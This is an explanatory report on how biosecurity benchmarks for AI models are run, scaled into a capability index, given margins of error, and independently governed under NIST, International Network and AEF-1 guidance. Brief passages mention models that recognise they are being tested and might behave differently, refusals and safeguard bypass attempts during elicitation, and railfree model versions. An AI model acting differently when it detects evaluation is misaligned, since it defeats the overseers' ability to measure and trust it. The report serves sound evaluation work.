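The evaluator can't add 6 points to every other old score, because a change may affect some models and not others. For example, when Reflection AI fixed the answer template that caused errors in Inspect, only the models that had copied the stray dollar sign could score higher as a result. A sensible approach is to rerun a few varied old models first, then rerun all of them if any score changes by more than chance would explain. Ten epochs of the original VCT require 3,220 answers per model, which is manageable, but agent tests take much longer.

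Even a rerun may not reproduce the original conditions. Developers can add filters to a model after its release, as Google did with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the model may refuse questions it used to answer. Comparing the number of refusals in the two runs would show whether this had happened.

If a developer has withdrawn a model, the evaluator can still use a new grader to score any answers it saved. Changes to prompts, tools or harnesses are harder to handle because the saved answers come from the old procedure. The evaluator can then leave the old score on the chart, clearly labelled, and estimate how much the change matters by running other, still available models through both procedures. Open-weight models are especially useful for this because an evaluator that keeps a copy can run them indefinitely. SecureBio's announcement doesn't explain how it handles reruns or withdrawn models.

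### Tests that become too easy

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological and other weapons of mass destruction. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that OpenAI's o1 scored about 87% on it, against 60% for human experts. A later model can therefore gain at most about 13 points. The real limit is probably lower, because most tests have some errors in their answer keys.

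LAB-Bench was also approaching saturation. On ProtocolQA, its section on laboratory protocols, o3 scored 78% and experts averaged 79%. There were still 22 points left to gain, but harder versions that can separate models again soon followed. Models score much lower on LABBench2, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 43.5% on OpenAI's open-ended version of ProtocolQA. However, a chart that joined o3's 78% to Sol's 43.5% would make it look as if OpenAI's models had become much worse at biology in little over a year.

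Benchmarks saturate question by question. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks in such benchmarks no longer provide useful information, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risk. An overall score hides this difference between tasks. If every leading model answers the same 60 of 100 questions correctly, a model that doubles its success rate on the other 40, from 25% to 50%, raises its overall score only from 70% to 80%.

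A test with a wide range of difficulty would last longer. However, the forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that spreading a fixed number of questions over many difficulty levels leaves few at each level, which makes the results noisier.

Difficult questions are also getting harder to write. In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, which he wrote on stepping down as director of SecureBio's AI group, Donoughe points out that experts can't supply reliable answers once models outperform them. He suggests tasks that people can check but not perform, such as predicting the results of new experiments. This wouldn't work for judging a new theory or research direction, whose value may take years to become clear. In the same post, SecureBio's executive director, Ben Mueller, says that experts score under 15% on World-Class Bio, the group's hardest knowledge test. GPT-5.6 Sol has reached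 68%.

A dashboard that runs for years therefore has to keep replacing its tests, and it needs a way to put the old and new ones on the same scale.

### Capability, difficulty and slope

SecureBio says that its index uses the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a general index of AI progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the original version. They model the score of model m on benchmark b as

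score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, both measured on the same scale. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope, α_b, controls how quickly scores rise around that point. It is steeper when the benchmark's questions are closer to each other in difficulty.

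Take two models with capabilities of 2 and 4, and two tests with a slope of 1.

| Test | Capability 2 | Capability 4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty 0 | 88% | 98% | 10 points |
| Difficulty 3 | 27% | 73% | 46 points |

The models are equally far apart in both rows, but the easy test makes them look similar. The easy test also measures both models poorly, because a one-point error in a score around 98% changes the estimated capability by about half a unit, compared with only 0.04 around 50%.

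Ho and colleagues estimated capability, difficulty and slope together, because none of them can be observed directly. They used least squares, which finds the values that minimise the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, and added a small penalty to discourage extreme values. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. The method can still work with these gaps if enough models have been tested on more than one benchmark.

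### Linking an old test to a new one

In the next example, the old test has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. An evaluator introduces a harder test and wants to compare model W, which took only the old test, with model Z, which took only the new one.

| Model | Old test | New test | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 73% | – | 1 |
| X | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Y | 95% | 50% | 3 |
| Z | – | 73% | 4 |

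Based on the old test, X has a capability of 2 and Y has a capability of 3. Y scored 50% on the new test, so that test's difficulty must also be 3. X is one unit less capable and scored 27%, as the formula predicts for a slope of 1. Z scored 73% on the new test, so its capability is 4. W also scored 73%, but its capability and Z's are three units apart because they took different tests.

This calculation needs both X and Y. With X alone, a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 1 would fit the data, but so would a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 2. In the second case Z's capability would be 3, and its lead over W would shrink from three units to two.

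Two linking models are barely enough if their scores are noisy. If Y had scored 93% on the old test instead of 95%, the same calculation would put Z at about 3.2. A two-point error on a nearly saturated test would remove almost a third of Z's apparent progress over W. Evaluators should introduce a new test while the old one still separates models well, and run a good number of models on both. If they wait until every current model scores above 95% on the old test, only older models can provide a reliable link, and some of those may no longer be available.

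The two versions of VCT need a link of this kind. Reflection AI could provide one for the text-only questions by also running several of its 13 open-weight models on the original set. The image questions would need a separate link, based on models that can read images.

The difficulty of a new test is also hard to estimate at first. If every model scores close to zero, the evaluator knows the test is hard but has little evidence of how hard. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. The estimate should improve as better models arrive and score in the middle of the range, but the revision may also change the values of models the evaluator has already ranked.

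### Fixing the scale

The scores alone don't determine the numbers on the scale. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, because only the difference between them matters. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. The evaluator therefore has to choose two values to fix the zero point and the size of a unit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. When they used other benchmarks as the anchor, the results changed little.

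For its public index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Ho and colleagues put the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so the conversion is roughly

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − 1.81) / (2.65 − 1.81)

The paper scores o3 at 2.51, which converts to 146.7 and is close to the 146.76 listed in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

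Even the anchors need precise descriptions. Anthropic released a second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, with an estimated capability of 1.97. Using that version in the formula would put o3 at 145.9. The reasoning effort for GPT-5 is also ambiguous. In the discussion under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch said it had set GPT-5 at medium effort to 150, but its later table gives 150 for GPT-5 at high effort.

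SecureBio doesn't name the anchors for the Bio Capabilities Index in its announcement, so readers can't tell how a biology score relates to a general one. Epoch scales its own subject indices to match the general ECI, so a model that scores 160 in mathematics does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. If SecureBio did the same, a model with a higher biology score than general score would be unusually good at biology for its overall ability. If it chose separate anchors, the two scores couldn't be meaningfully compared.

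It is also unclear which version of the method SecureBio used. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a newer version that combines item response theory with Bayesian statistics. Item response theory is a technique from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams, and Bayesian statistics builds uncertainty into the estimates. The basic quantities are similar in both versions, but the values and their margins of error could differ.

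A biology index probably needs its own fit, because the 38 benchmarks in the 2025 paper include general science tests but none dedicated to biology. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a similar problem with cybersecurity. The general index contained almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch added 34 and refitted the model.

### How far one number can go

The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't strictly true, but it works fairly well for general benchmarks. On those with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained 81% of the variation on average. The exceptions followed a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved identifying places from images, while Gemini models showed roughly the opposite.

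Biology tests could easily produce similar exceptions, since some consist of questions about photographs of experiments and others require writing code. In April, GPT-5.5 set a record among OpenAI's models on VCT but not on any ABC-Bench task. Two models with the same index could therefore raise different concerns, one because it can troubleshoot laboratory work and the other because it can run design software. The dashboard also shows scores for individual tests, which anyone deciding on safeguards should look at first.

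The index also depends on which tests go into it and how the evaluator divides them. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. If the index counts VCT and the two tests modelled on it separately, an AI model that is good at this style of question benefits three times. Counting both the full VCT and its text-only subset would also give the text-only questions extra weight. SecureBio could reduce the problem by fitting the statistical model to individual questions instead of overall scores. Ho and colleagues couldn't do that because many benchmarks don't publish results for each question, but SecureBio can use its own records.

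In another respect, SecureBio has better data than Epoch. SecureBio runs everything on its dashboard through one pipeline, so it can choose which models take which tests. Epoch collects many scores from outside sources, which don't always test models in the same way, and developers may report only their best results. Epoch limits this bias by running some benchmarks itself and using independent leaderboards.

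Developers can also train models to do well on particular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues checked for this by estimating capability twice, once using benchmarks that major developers report and once using benchmarks they don't. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which could easily be chance. SecureBio could try a similar check, because it licenses VCT to developers but keeps ABLE for independent assessments. With so few tests, though, it would be hard to distinguish special preparation for VCT from a real difference between knowledge and agent skills.

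### Refusals in the index

Refusals distort an index more than a single table of scores. SecureBio found that GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the human pathogen test. If a model refuses that share of a test and answers 68% of the rest correctly, it scores 44% when refusals count as wrong. With a slope of 1, the refusals lower its estimated capability by about one unit.

They can also distort the scores of other models. Suppose the linking models would have scored 50% on a new test, but they refuse a fifth of the questions and score 40%. The evaluator will then overestimate the test's difficulty by about 0.4 units. Every later model that answers all the questions will be rated about 0.4 units too high, so the chart will overstate progress.

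Excluding refusals can cause the opposite error. If the linking models refuse the hardest questions, their corrected scores will make the new test look easier than it is, and later models that answer everything will look less capable than they are. The safest links are railfree models, or ordinary models that rarely refuse. Such links may be scarce for agent tests such as ABLE, which many models refuse outright. Epoch requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model a general score. A biology index with a similar minimum should probably count only results with low refusal rates.

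### Reading the units

A gain of 5 points on the index is supposed to represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale, but this depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% fitted the data about as well as the S-shaped curve, so the scores don't show which shape is right. The forum post *General capability* makes a similar criticism, comparing the ECI to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as from 85 to 100.

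This assumption affects the ranking of models less than the distances between them, so claims that one model is ahead of another are more reliable than claims that biological capability grew twice as fast this year as last year. A 10-point rise also doesn't measure how much the risk has increased.

Epoch makes its numbers easier to interpret by plotting the score that a model with a given ECI would be expected to get on each benchmark. A similar chart for biology would let readers translate an index value into, say, an expected VCT score and compare it with the 22.1% that expert virologists averaged.

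### Old values that change

Epoch estimates model values and test difficulties together, so a model's value can change even if nobody has tested it again. New results for other models may change the estimated difficulty of a test the model was given years ago. One of Epoch's tables lists o1 at 142.3, and a later one lists it at 142.7.

That 0.4-point change is equivalent to 11 days of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, which was 0.55 units, or about 13 ECI points, a year. It is also much smaller than the uncertainty in a typical score. For example, Epoch's table gives o3 a range of 143.9 to 148.9. The table gives no range for GPT-5, presumably because Epoch fixed its value at 150 as an anchor.

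An index with fewer tests and fewer linking models could change more. If someone used the index as a threshold for stronger safeguards, a model could cross that threshold without any new evidence about what it can do. A threshold based on a score on a named version of a test, run with stated settings, would avoid this problem.

The evaluator could instead freeze the difficulty and slope of each established test and estimate only the capability of new models. Old values would then stay the same, along with any mistakes in the original estimates. A good compromise would be to freeze the values between announced revisions, rerun the whole calculation at each revision, and publish the old and new values side by side. Each download or chart should include the revision date so that readers don't mistake a change in the calculation for a change in a model.

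## The NIST and International Network guidance: what to hold fixed and what to adapt

Two official documents from 2026 give general advice on running tests like SecureBio's. In January, CAISI, the testing body within the American standards agency NIST, released a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March. The second document is the *Best Practice* guide to automated evaluation from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The Network completed the guide in July, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide builds on AI 800-2 and still cites the January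 draft.

Both documents are voluntary, and neither is specific to biology. The Network wrote for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading, so its advice suits a written test such as VCT. The advice does not cover agent tests, uplift studies or tests of safeguards, which would include BioTIER. NIST's draft covers agents, and the Network plans to work on them next. In November NIST published a separate draft on uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until 22 February. "SI" stands for super intelligence. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that CAISI has also adopted the term in its new name, CAISSI.

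### Fixed grading, adaptable settings

The Network separates how a model produces its answers, which depends on the prompt, reasoning effort and other settings, from how the evaluator judges them. Every model should always be judged with the same criteria, rubric and grader. How strictly to standardise the prompts and settings depends on the aim. If the aim is to find out what a model is capable of, a prompt that works badly on that model reveals little.

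Prompts and grading are treated differently because a better prompt can bring out an ability the model already has, whereas a more lenient rubric only changes the score. Suppose a prompt encourages a model to list five possible causes of a failed experiment instead of committing to one. A strict rubric would mark that answer wrong, and a lenient one might mark it right. If the evaluator changes both the prompt and the rubric, nobody can tell from the score whether the model has become better at diagnosis.

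The Network accepts that evaluators may need to refine a rubric after seeing some early answers. They can still keep grading fixed across models, and the comparison fair, by regrading every model's saved answers with the final version.

NIST also runs a testing programme that grades all models in the same way. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that developers can submit models for tests on hidden datasets, initially in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST supplies the data, metrics and scoring.

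### Two scores for each model

The Network lets evaluators choose between common and adapted settings based on their aim. Biological tests often have aims that call for both, so it makes sense to report both a score under common settings and the best score the evaluator could elicit, as with harnesses.

In a hypothetical example, an outside evaluator gives two models, R and S, a benchmark called LabFix, which has 400 questions about why a routine laboratory experiment failed.

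| Model | Common settings | Best elicited | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 54% | 57% | 3 points |
| S | 49% | 61% | 12 points |

With only the first column, S looks like the weaker model, and its developer might choose safeguards that are too light. If the report gives only the second column, readers can't tell how much of S's lead comes from the evaluator's skill at prompting it. The 12-point difference shows that the common settings suited S badly. The common-settings score is also easier for another evaluator to reproduce. If a second team gets 49% with those settings but only 55% after its own elicitation, the test is probably working and the two teams differ in how well they elicited the model.

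Common settings may favour one model, much as a shared harness can. Choosing them before testing either model at least prevents the evaluator from favouring one on purpose. The second, best-elicited score for each model then gives some idea of how much the choice mattered. Those scores need their own control, which is giving each model the same amount of tuning.

Reporting both scores adds some work, but most of the work of elicitation is tuning, and the common-settings run needs none.

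### From the aim to the finished record

The Network asks evaluators to state, before they run any tests, why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure. LabFix, for example, might measure the ability to diagnose failed routine experiments from a written description. The definition should also list what the test leaves out, such as hands-on skill and the interpretation of images. The Network considers it best practice to preregister by agreeing on the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before getting access to the model. The French evaluation institute INESIA, whose advice UK AISI summarises, suggests asking what decision the work will inform and which results would change that decision.

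**Split the questions.** An evaluator who tunes a prompt on the same questions that produce the final score will overestimate the model, for the same reason that the highest of several harness scores tends to be too high. If chance shifts each score by about 3 points, the best of 22 equally good prompts will look almost 6 points better than it really is. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets:

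- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions, for trying things out by hand;
- a tuning set with 70–80% of the questions, for choosing prompts and settings;
- an evaluation set with the remaining 20–30%, which the evaluator doesn't look at until tuning is over.

LabFix's 400 questions could be split into sets of 5, 295 and 100, but the final score would then rest on only a quarter of the test. At a score of 50%, a single run on 100 questions has a standard error of 5 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for all 400. The Network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions matters more. For a biology test with a few hundred questions, which are expensive to write, a smaller tuning set is probably better. The evaluator could also tune on similar questions from another test and save the whole benchmark for the final run.

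Evaluators should record every setting, including those in STREAM's elicitation criteria, the reasoning effort, and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. They should also record any attempts to get past safeguards. Answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, for example because of how the provider groups requests together.

The provider matters because two companies can serve the same model differently. One may shorten the context, which is the amount of text the model can take in at once, or use quantisation, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Evaluators using restricted biology questions should also note whether the provider keeps a copy of what they send. The Network wants evaluators to record each change they make during tuning, why they made it, and how it affected the score, including for settings they later discarded.

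The Network suggests giving each test a three-part version number, such as 1.2.0. The first part goes up when the design changes significantly, the second for additions or adjustments, and the third for bug fixes. SecureBio's July release of VCT, which has 279 questions instead of 322, would clearly need a new first number. A bug fix such as a repair to the answer template would change only the third number, but it could raise some models' scores by several points. Evaluators should therefore compare scores across any two versions only after checking that the change didn't affect scores, or after regrading the old answers.

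When an AI model grades written answers, people should mark a representative sample of the same answers to check its grading. Suppose they mark 200 and find that the grader was too lenient on 14 and too strict on 4. The grader has overstated the score by (14 − 4)/200, or 5 points. An evaluator could subtract 5 points from the grader's score on the full set, which is the basic idea behind prediction-powered inference, one of the techniques the Network mentions. The correction has a standard error of about √18/200, or 2 points. The sample should include answers from every model, since a grader might be accurate for R and too lenient for S.

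A short trial run can catch faults before the evaluator pays for the full test. Evaluators should then keep every input and output, the grader's reasoning, and the exact version of the code, and label which runs were trials and which were final. Reading these logs can reveal problems that don't show up in an average score, such as formatting errors, subtle refusals, or a model that found the answers online. The Network also asks evaluators to report any signs that a model recognised it was being tested, because it might behave differently in ordinary use, though a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

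A model can perform below its normal level because of quantisation, a software bug or a wrongly formatted prompt. The Network's guidance is to check for this by comparing results on the exploratory set with published scores. With two to five questions, this check would reveal only a complete breakdown, because a model that normally scores 60% will get two or fewer out of five right about a third of the time even when nothing is wrong. Running a few hundred questions from a public test with a known score would be much more sensitive, provided the evaluator copies the published conditions.

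The finished record for model S might look like this. It has more detail than a developer would normally put in a public report under STREAM.

| Item | Common settings | Best elicited |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Compare S with R | Find how much S can do |
| Test | LabFix 1.2.0, 100 evaluation questions | Same |
| Model | S, version of 2 June | Same |
| Provider | Developer's API, full context, no data kept | Same |
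| Tuning | None | 22 prompts and three effort levels on 295 questions |
| Prompt | Standard | Number 17, which asks S to rule out other causes first |
| Reasoning effort | Medium | Maximum |
| Sampling | Temperature 1, one attempt per run | Same |
| Tools | None | None |
| Safeguards | Filters off, learned refusals remain, no attempts to bypass them | Same |
| Final runs | 10 | 10 |
| Refusals | 4 of 1,000 answers, counted as wrong | 2 of 1,000, counted as wrong |
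| Grader | Model G with rubric 3 | Same |
| Human check of 200 answers | 6 marks too lenient, 6 too strict | 7 too lenient, 5 too strict |
| Serving check | 81% on a public biology test; developer reports 82% | Same |
| Code and logs | Code version 4f2a9c, runs 31–40 | Code version 4f2a9c, runs 41–50 |
| Score | 49% | 61% |
| Standard error, these questions only | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |
| Standard error, similar questions | 4.2 points | 4.1 points |

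### Two margins of error for one score

SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score on VCT as 52.0% ± 0.3%. A simple calculation for 322 questions produces a standard error about nine times as large:

√(0.52 × 0.48 / 322) = 0.028, or 2.8 points

Both figures can be correct. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; published as NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. The first is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, and the second is how well it would do on the wider set of similar questions that the test represents.

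Only the variation between runs makes benchmark accuracy uncertain, while generalized accuracy also depends on the choice of questions. With n questions and k runs of each, the two standard errors are

benchmark accuracy: √(W / (n × k))

generalized accuracy: √((B + W/k) / n)

W is the average variance between runs on the same question, and B is the variance between questions in the model's chance of success. When every answer is scored right or wrong, B and W add up to p(1 − p), where p is the model's overall accuracy. This sum is about 0.25 for GPT-5.5.

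SecureBio's ±0.3 is far too small to include uncertainty from the choice of questions, so it must describe variation between runs. If it is a standard error from ten runs, the within-question variance W is about 0.03 and the between-question variance B is about 0.22. That would mean GPT-5.5 got most questions right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time. Its standard error for generalized accuracy would be about 2.6 points, slightly below the simple estimate of 2.8, because averaging ten runs removes most of the noise within each question. To halve that standard error, SecureBio would need about four times as many questions.

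The small margin is right for a claim about GPT-5.5's performance on VCT itself, but a claim about virology troubleshooting in general needs the larger one. Even the larger margin is optimistic, because it is calculated as if the 322 questions were a random sample, although SecureBio filtered them and left out some hazardous topics.

Keller and colleagues also tried a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model, on results from 22 models and three general benchmarks. Its simplest form resembles the formula behind SecureBio's index but gives each question its own difficulty. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, says the method gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower margins of error. However, the method requires extra assumptions, only some of which evaluators can check against the data.

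The estimated difficulties can also help evaluators check the difficulty labels given by question writers. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, these labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the AI models. Biology evaluators who want easy, medium and hard questions should probably check the labels against results from several models.

### Comparing two models question by question

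When two models take the same test, an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores and may hardly change the difference between them. Treating the scores as if they came from separate tests ignores this and usually makes the comparison look less certain than it is.

Suppose model A gets 167 of 322 questions right (52%) and model B gets 154 (48%), with one run each. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.9 points, so a 4-point lead would be weak evidence that A is better. The table shows two ways these totals could arise.

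| | Models mostly agree | Models often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 137 | 87 |
| Only A right | 30 | 80 |
| Only B right | 17 | 67 |
| Both wrong | 138 | 88 |
| A's lead | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |
| Standard error of the lead | 2.1 points | 3.8 points |

In the first case, A's lead is almost twice its standard error, which is decent evidence that A is better at questions of this kind. In the second, the lead is about one standard error and could easily be chance. The two average scores are the same in both cases, so readers can't tell the cases apart unless the evaluator publishes the counts or the standard error of the difference.

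When each model has several runs, the evaluator can subtract model B's average score on each question from model A's. The standard error of A's lead is the standard deviation of those differences divided by the square root of the number of questions. It measures the uncertainty in a claim about how the models would compare on similar questions.

The same formula gives a rough idea of how many questions a test needs. If s is the standard deviation of the differences and δ is the smallest lead worth detecting, then

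n ≈ (2.8 × s / δ)²

gives an 80% chance of detecting that lead at the usual 5% significance level. In the case where the models mostly agree, s is about 0.38, so detecting a 5-point lead takes around 450 questions. A test the size of VCT would reliably detect only leads of about 6 points. More runs would help somewhat by reducing s.

For R and S, suppose s is 0.35 after ten runs. On 100 questions, any difference then has a standard error of 3.5 points. S's 12-point improvement over its own common-settings score is therefore convincing, but neither S's 4-point lead over R with the best settings nor R's 5-point lead with the common settings is. Because the common settings needed no tuning, the evaluator can also use them to run both models on the 295 tuning questions. If R still leads by 5 points on all 395, the standard error falls to about 1.8 points and the lead becomes fairly clear.

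### Comments on the NIST draft

CAISI said it didn't plan to publish the comments it received, but some groups posted their own. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft concentrates too much on accuracy and too little on reliability. The researchers tested 14 models over more than 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy had risen steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability had improved only marginally. The draft treats the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but the researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, along with tests of whether a model still succeeds when the evaluator rewords the task.

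Their argument matters for misuse because an average score can hide how much a model gains from repeated attempts. Two models could both score 70%, with one failing the same 30% of questions every time and the other having a 30% chance of failing any question on each attempt. After three attempts, the first would still have solved 70% of the questions, but the second would have solved about 97% at least once (1 − 0.3³). That inconsistency is a weakness for a hospital that wants dependable answers, but it could make the model more useful to an attacker who can recognise a correct answer and keep trying. Evaluators can tell which kind of model they have tested from the results of their repeated runs, but readers can't if only the average is published.

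A group of 18 civil-rights and civil-society organisations, led by the National Fair Housing Alliance, objected to the first part of the draft, on choosing what to measure. Their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) asks NIST to require tests for discrimination in high-stakes uses and to support benchmarks designed for particular fields. The Alliance had tried the draft's methods on models that recommend homes to buyers and concluded that even a well-run evaluation can miss the most important harms if its aim doesn't include them. The criticism also applies to biology, where an evaluator could follow every step for LabFix and learn nothing about a model's ability to design proteins.

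The Alliance also checked the raw answers by hand and found faults that automatic scoring had missed, including invented facts and broken prompt templates. It therefore wants human review, red-teaming and field tests alongside automated benchmarks. It was also concerned that a provider might withdraw the grading model, which would break the evaluation. Biology evaluators who plan to track progress for years could use an open-weight grader and keep a copy.

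In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), The Box Commons focuses more on how people use the results. It expects evaluations to influence certification, regulation and insurance, and asks NIST to address those uses and the non-technical readers who will rely on the results. A score such as 52.0% ± 0.3% could mislead those readers unless a sentence explains what the margin covers.

### The EU Code of Practice

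The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets stricter expectations for the developers that sign it. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Network notes that Appendix 3 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

Internal validity is whether a result is correct for the test as the evaluator ran it. It suffers if the grader misreads clear answers or the evaluator tunes a prompt on the evaluation questions. External validity is how well the result holds outside the test. Even if LabFix has excellent internal validity, its results might be weak evidence of whether S would help a novice at the bench, who may describe the problem badly or misunderstand the advice. Establishing that requires evidence from outside the benchmark, such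 as an uplift study.

A test is reproducible if someone else can repeat it under the same conditions and get a consistent result. The run record makes this possible in principle, but biology evaluators often can't publish their questions. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, in an article that UK AISI summarises, argues that evaluators should be as transparent as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding sensitive datasets. Under that approach, the public could see most of the record for S, and an outside evaluator with secure access to the questions could repeat the run.

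## AEF-1: conditions for independent testing and reporting

AEF-1 is a standard that covers whether an evaluator had a reason to favour the developer and whether the developer could remove results it disliked. Readers can't learn either from a run record, even a complete one. The standard's full title is "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations", and Transluce's *Governance* page dates it to 4 December 2025. Members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI systems, wrote it. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, founded and chairs the network, and SecureBio is one of the co-authors. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the invitation to the public launch, also lists speakers from METR and the research organisation RAND.

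The standard is about 19 pages long, includes a checklist for evaluators to fill in, and isn't specific to biology. SecureBio describes how it applies AEF-1 under five headings: access, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, transparency and sensitive information.

### How SecureBio applies the standard

An evaluator needs enough access to the model to support its conclusions. SecureBio asks for a version as close as possible to the one the developer will release, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It also asks for a railfree version. It discloses which configurations it had for each test, and if its access was too limited to judge something, it says so in the public report. Otherwise, readers could mistake a low score from a restricted test for evidence of a weak model.

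Section 2.2 of AEF-1 sets the condition that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest. SecureBio can still accept payment under these rules. It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, takes no money for other assessments, and discloses in each public report whether it received funding. It never accepts funding that depends on the results. A fixed fee is much safer than a bonus for a favourable report, but an evaluator that hopes for another contract still has some reason to please the developer. SecureBio also licenses its tests to developers, so the same disclosure should cover any licence fees.

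SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports. The reports list the tests, harnesses, tools, settings and dates of access. The developer sees a draft and can point out confidential business information, but it may not redact results to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. SecureBio withholds hazardous information. To decide what counts as hazardous, it uses the prompts in its BioTIER benchmark that models should refuse, or advice from academics, civil society and governments, or both.

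If SecureBio redacts something, it indicates whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions. That is useful, but a redaction can prevent readers from comparing scores even when the conclusions still hold. For example, if a developer treats the token budget of an agent test as a trade secret, the report can still support the claim that the model beat the experts, but readers can't compare its score with that of a rival whose budget they know. Evaluators should probably state separately whether a redaction affects comparisons.

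Where public disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. This has already let readers see that OpenAI described GPT-5.5's guardrails more favourably than SecureBio did. SecureBio's policy of publishing corrections also applies to these reports.

### Conflicts of interest that the checklist misses

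*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out gaps in the disclosure rules. One checklist question is whether anyone on the evaluation team also works for the developer or a direct competitor. A team can truthfully answer no even if a member left the company last month, has just finished a consulting job there or is considering an offer from it. When METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR still answered no. Readers could find out about the talks from METR's own list of disclosures, which is Bak-Coleman's source, but not from the checklist answer alone.

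Scientific journals usually deal with this problem by requiring authors to disclose competing interests from a set period. *PNAS*, for example, uses the previous 48 months. AEF-1 could adopt a similar period and add a question about job offers without becoming much longer.

Section 2.2 also covers only control by the developer whose model is being tested. AEF-1 doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator, although the competitor could gain from a bad result. The evaluator would have to disclose any shares the competitor held. In November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire as an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator that works inside the company. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. The public announcements don't indicate whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but the example shows why the rule should mention competitors.

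A complete ban on such ties could be impractical in biology. The Frontier Model Forum says people who know both AI and a field such as biosecurity are rare. Some of them will have worked for a developer. A rule that American heart associations use when writing medical guidelines might work better. An expert with ties to a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. In a biological evaluation, an expert with similar ties could help write questions but leave the grading and conclusions to others.

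Bak-Coleman (2026) also objects, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, that evaluators don't have to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies. The issue affects much of the network because, according to the paper, many of its twelve members grew with money from effective altruist charities. A donor with a large shareholding could have as much interest in a result as the developer. Section 2.4's general duty to disclose potential conflicts might cover some of these cases, but a specific question about donors' stakes would be harder to overlook.

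Disclosure forms cannot stop an evaluator from worrying that it will lose access to the next model if its report is unfavourable. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and AI companies. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that many evaluators are small and therefore vulnerable to becoming financially dependent on the companies they assess.

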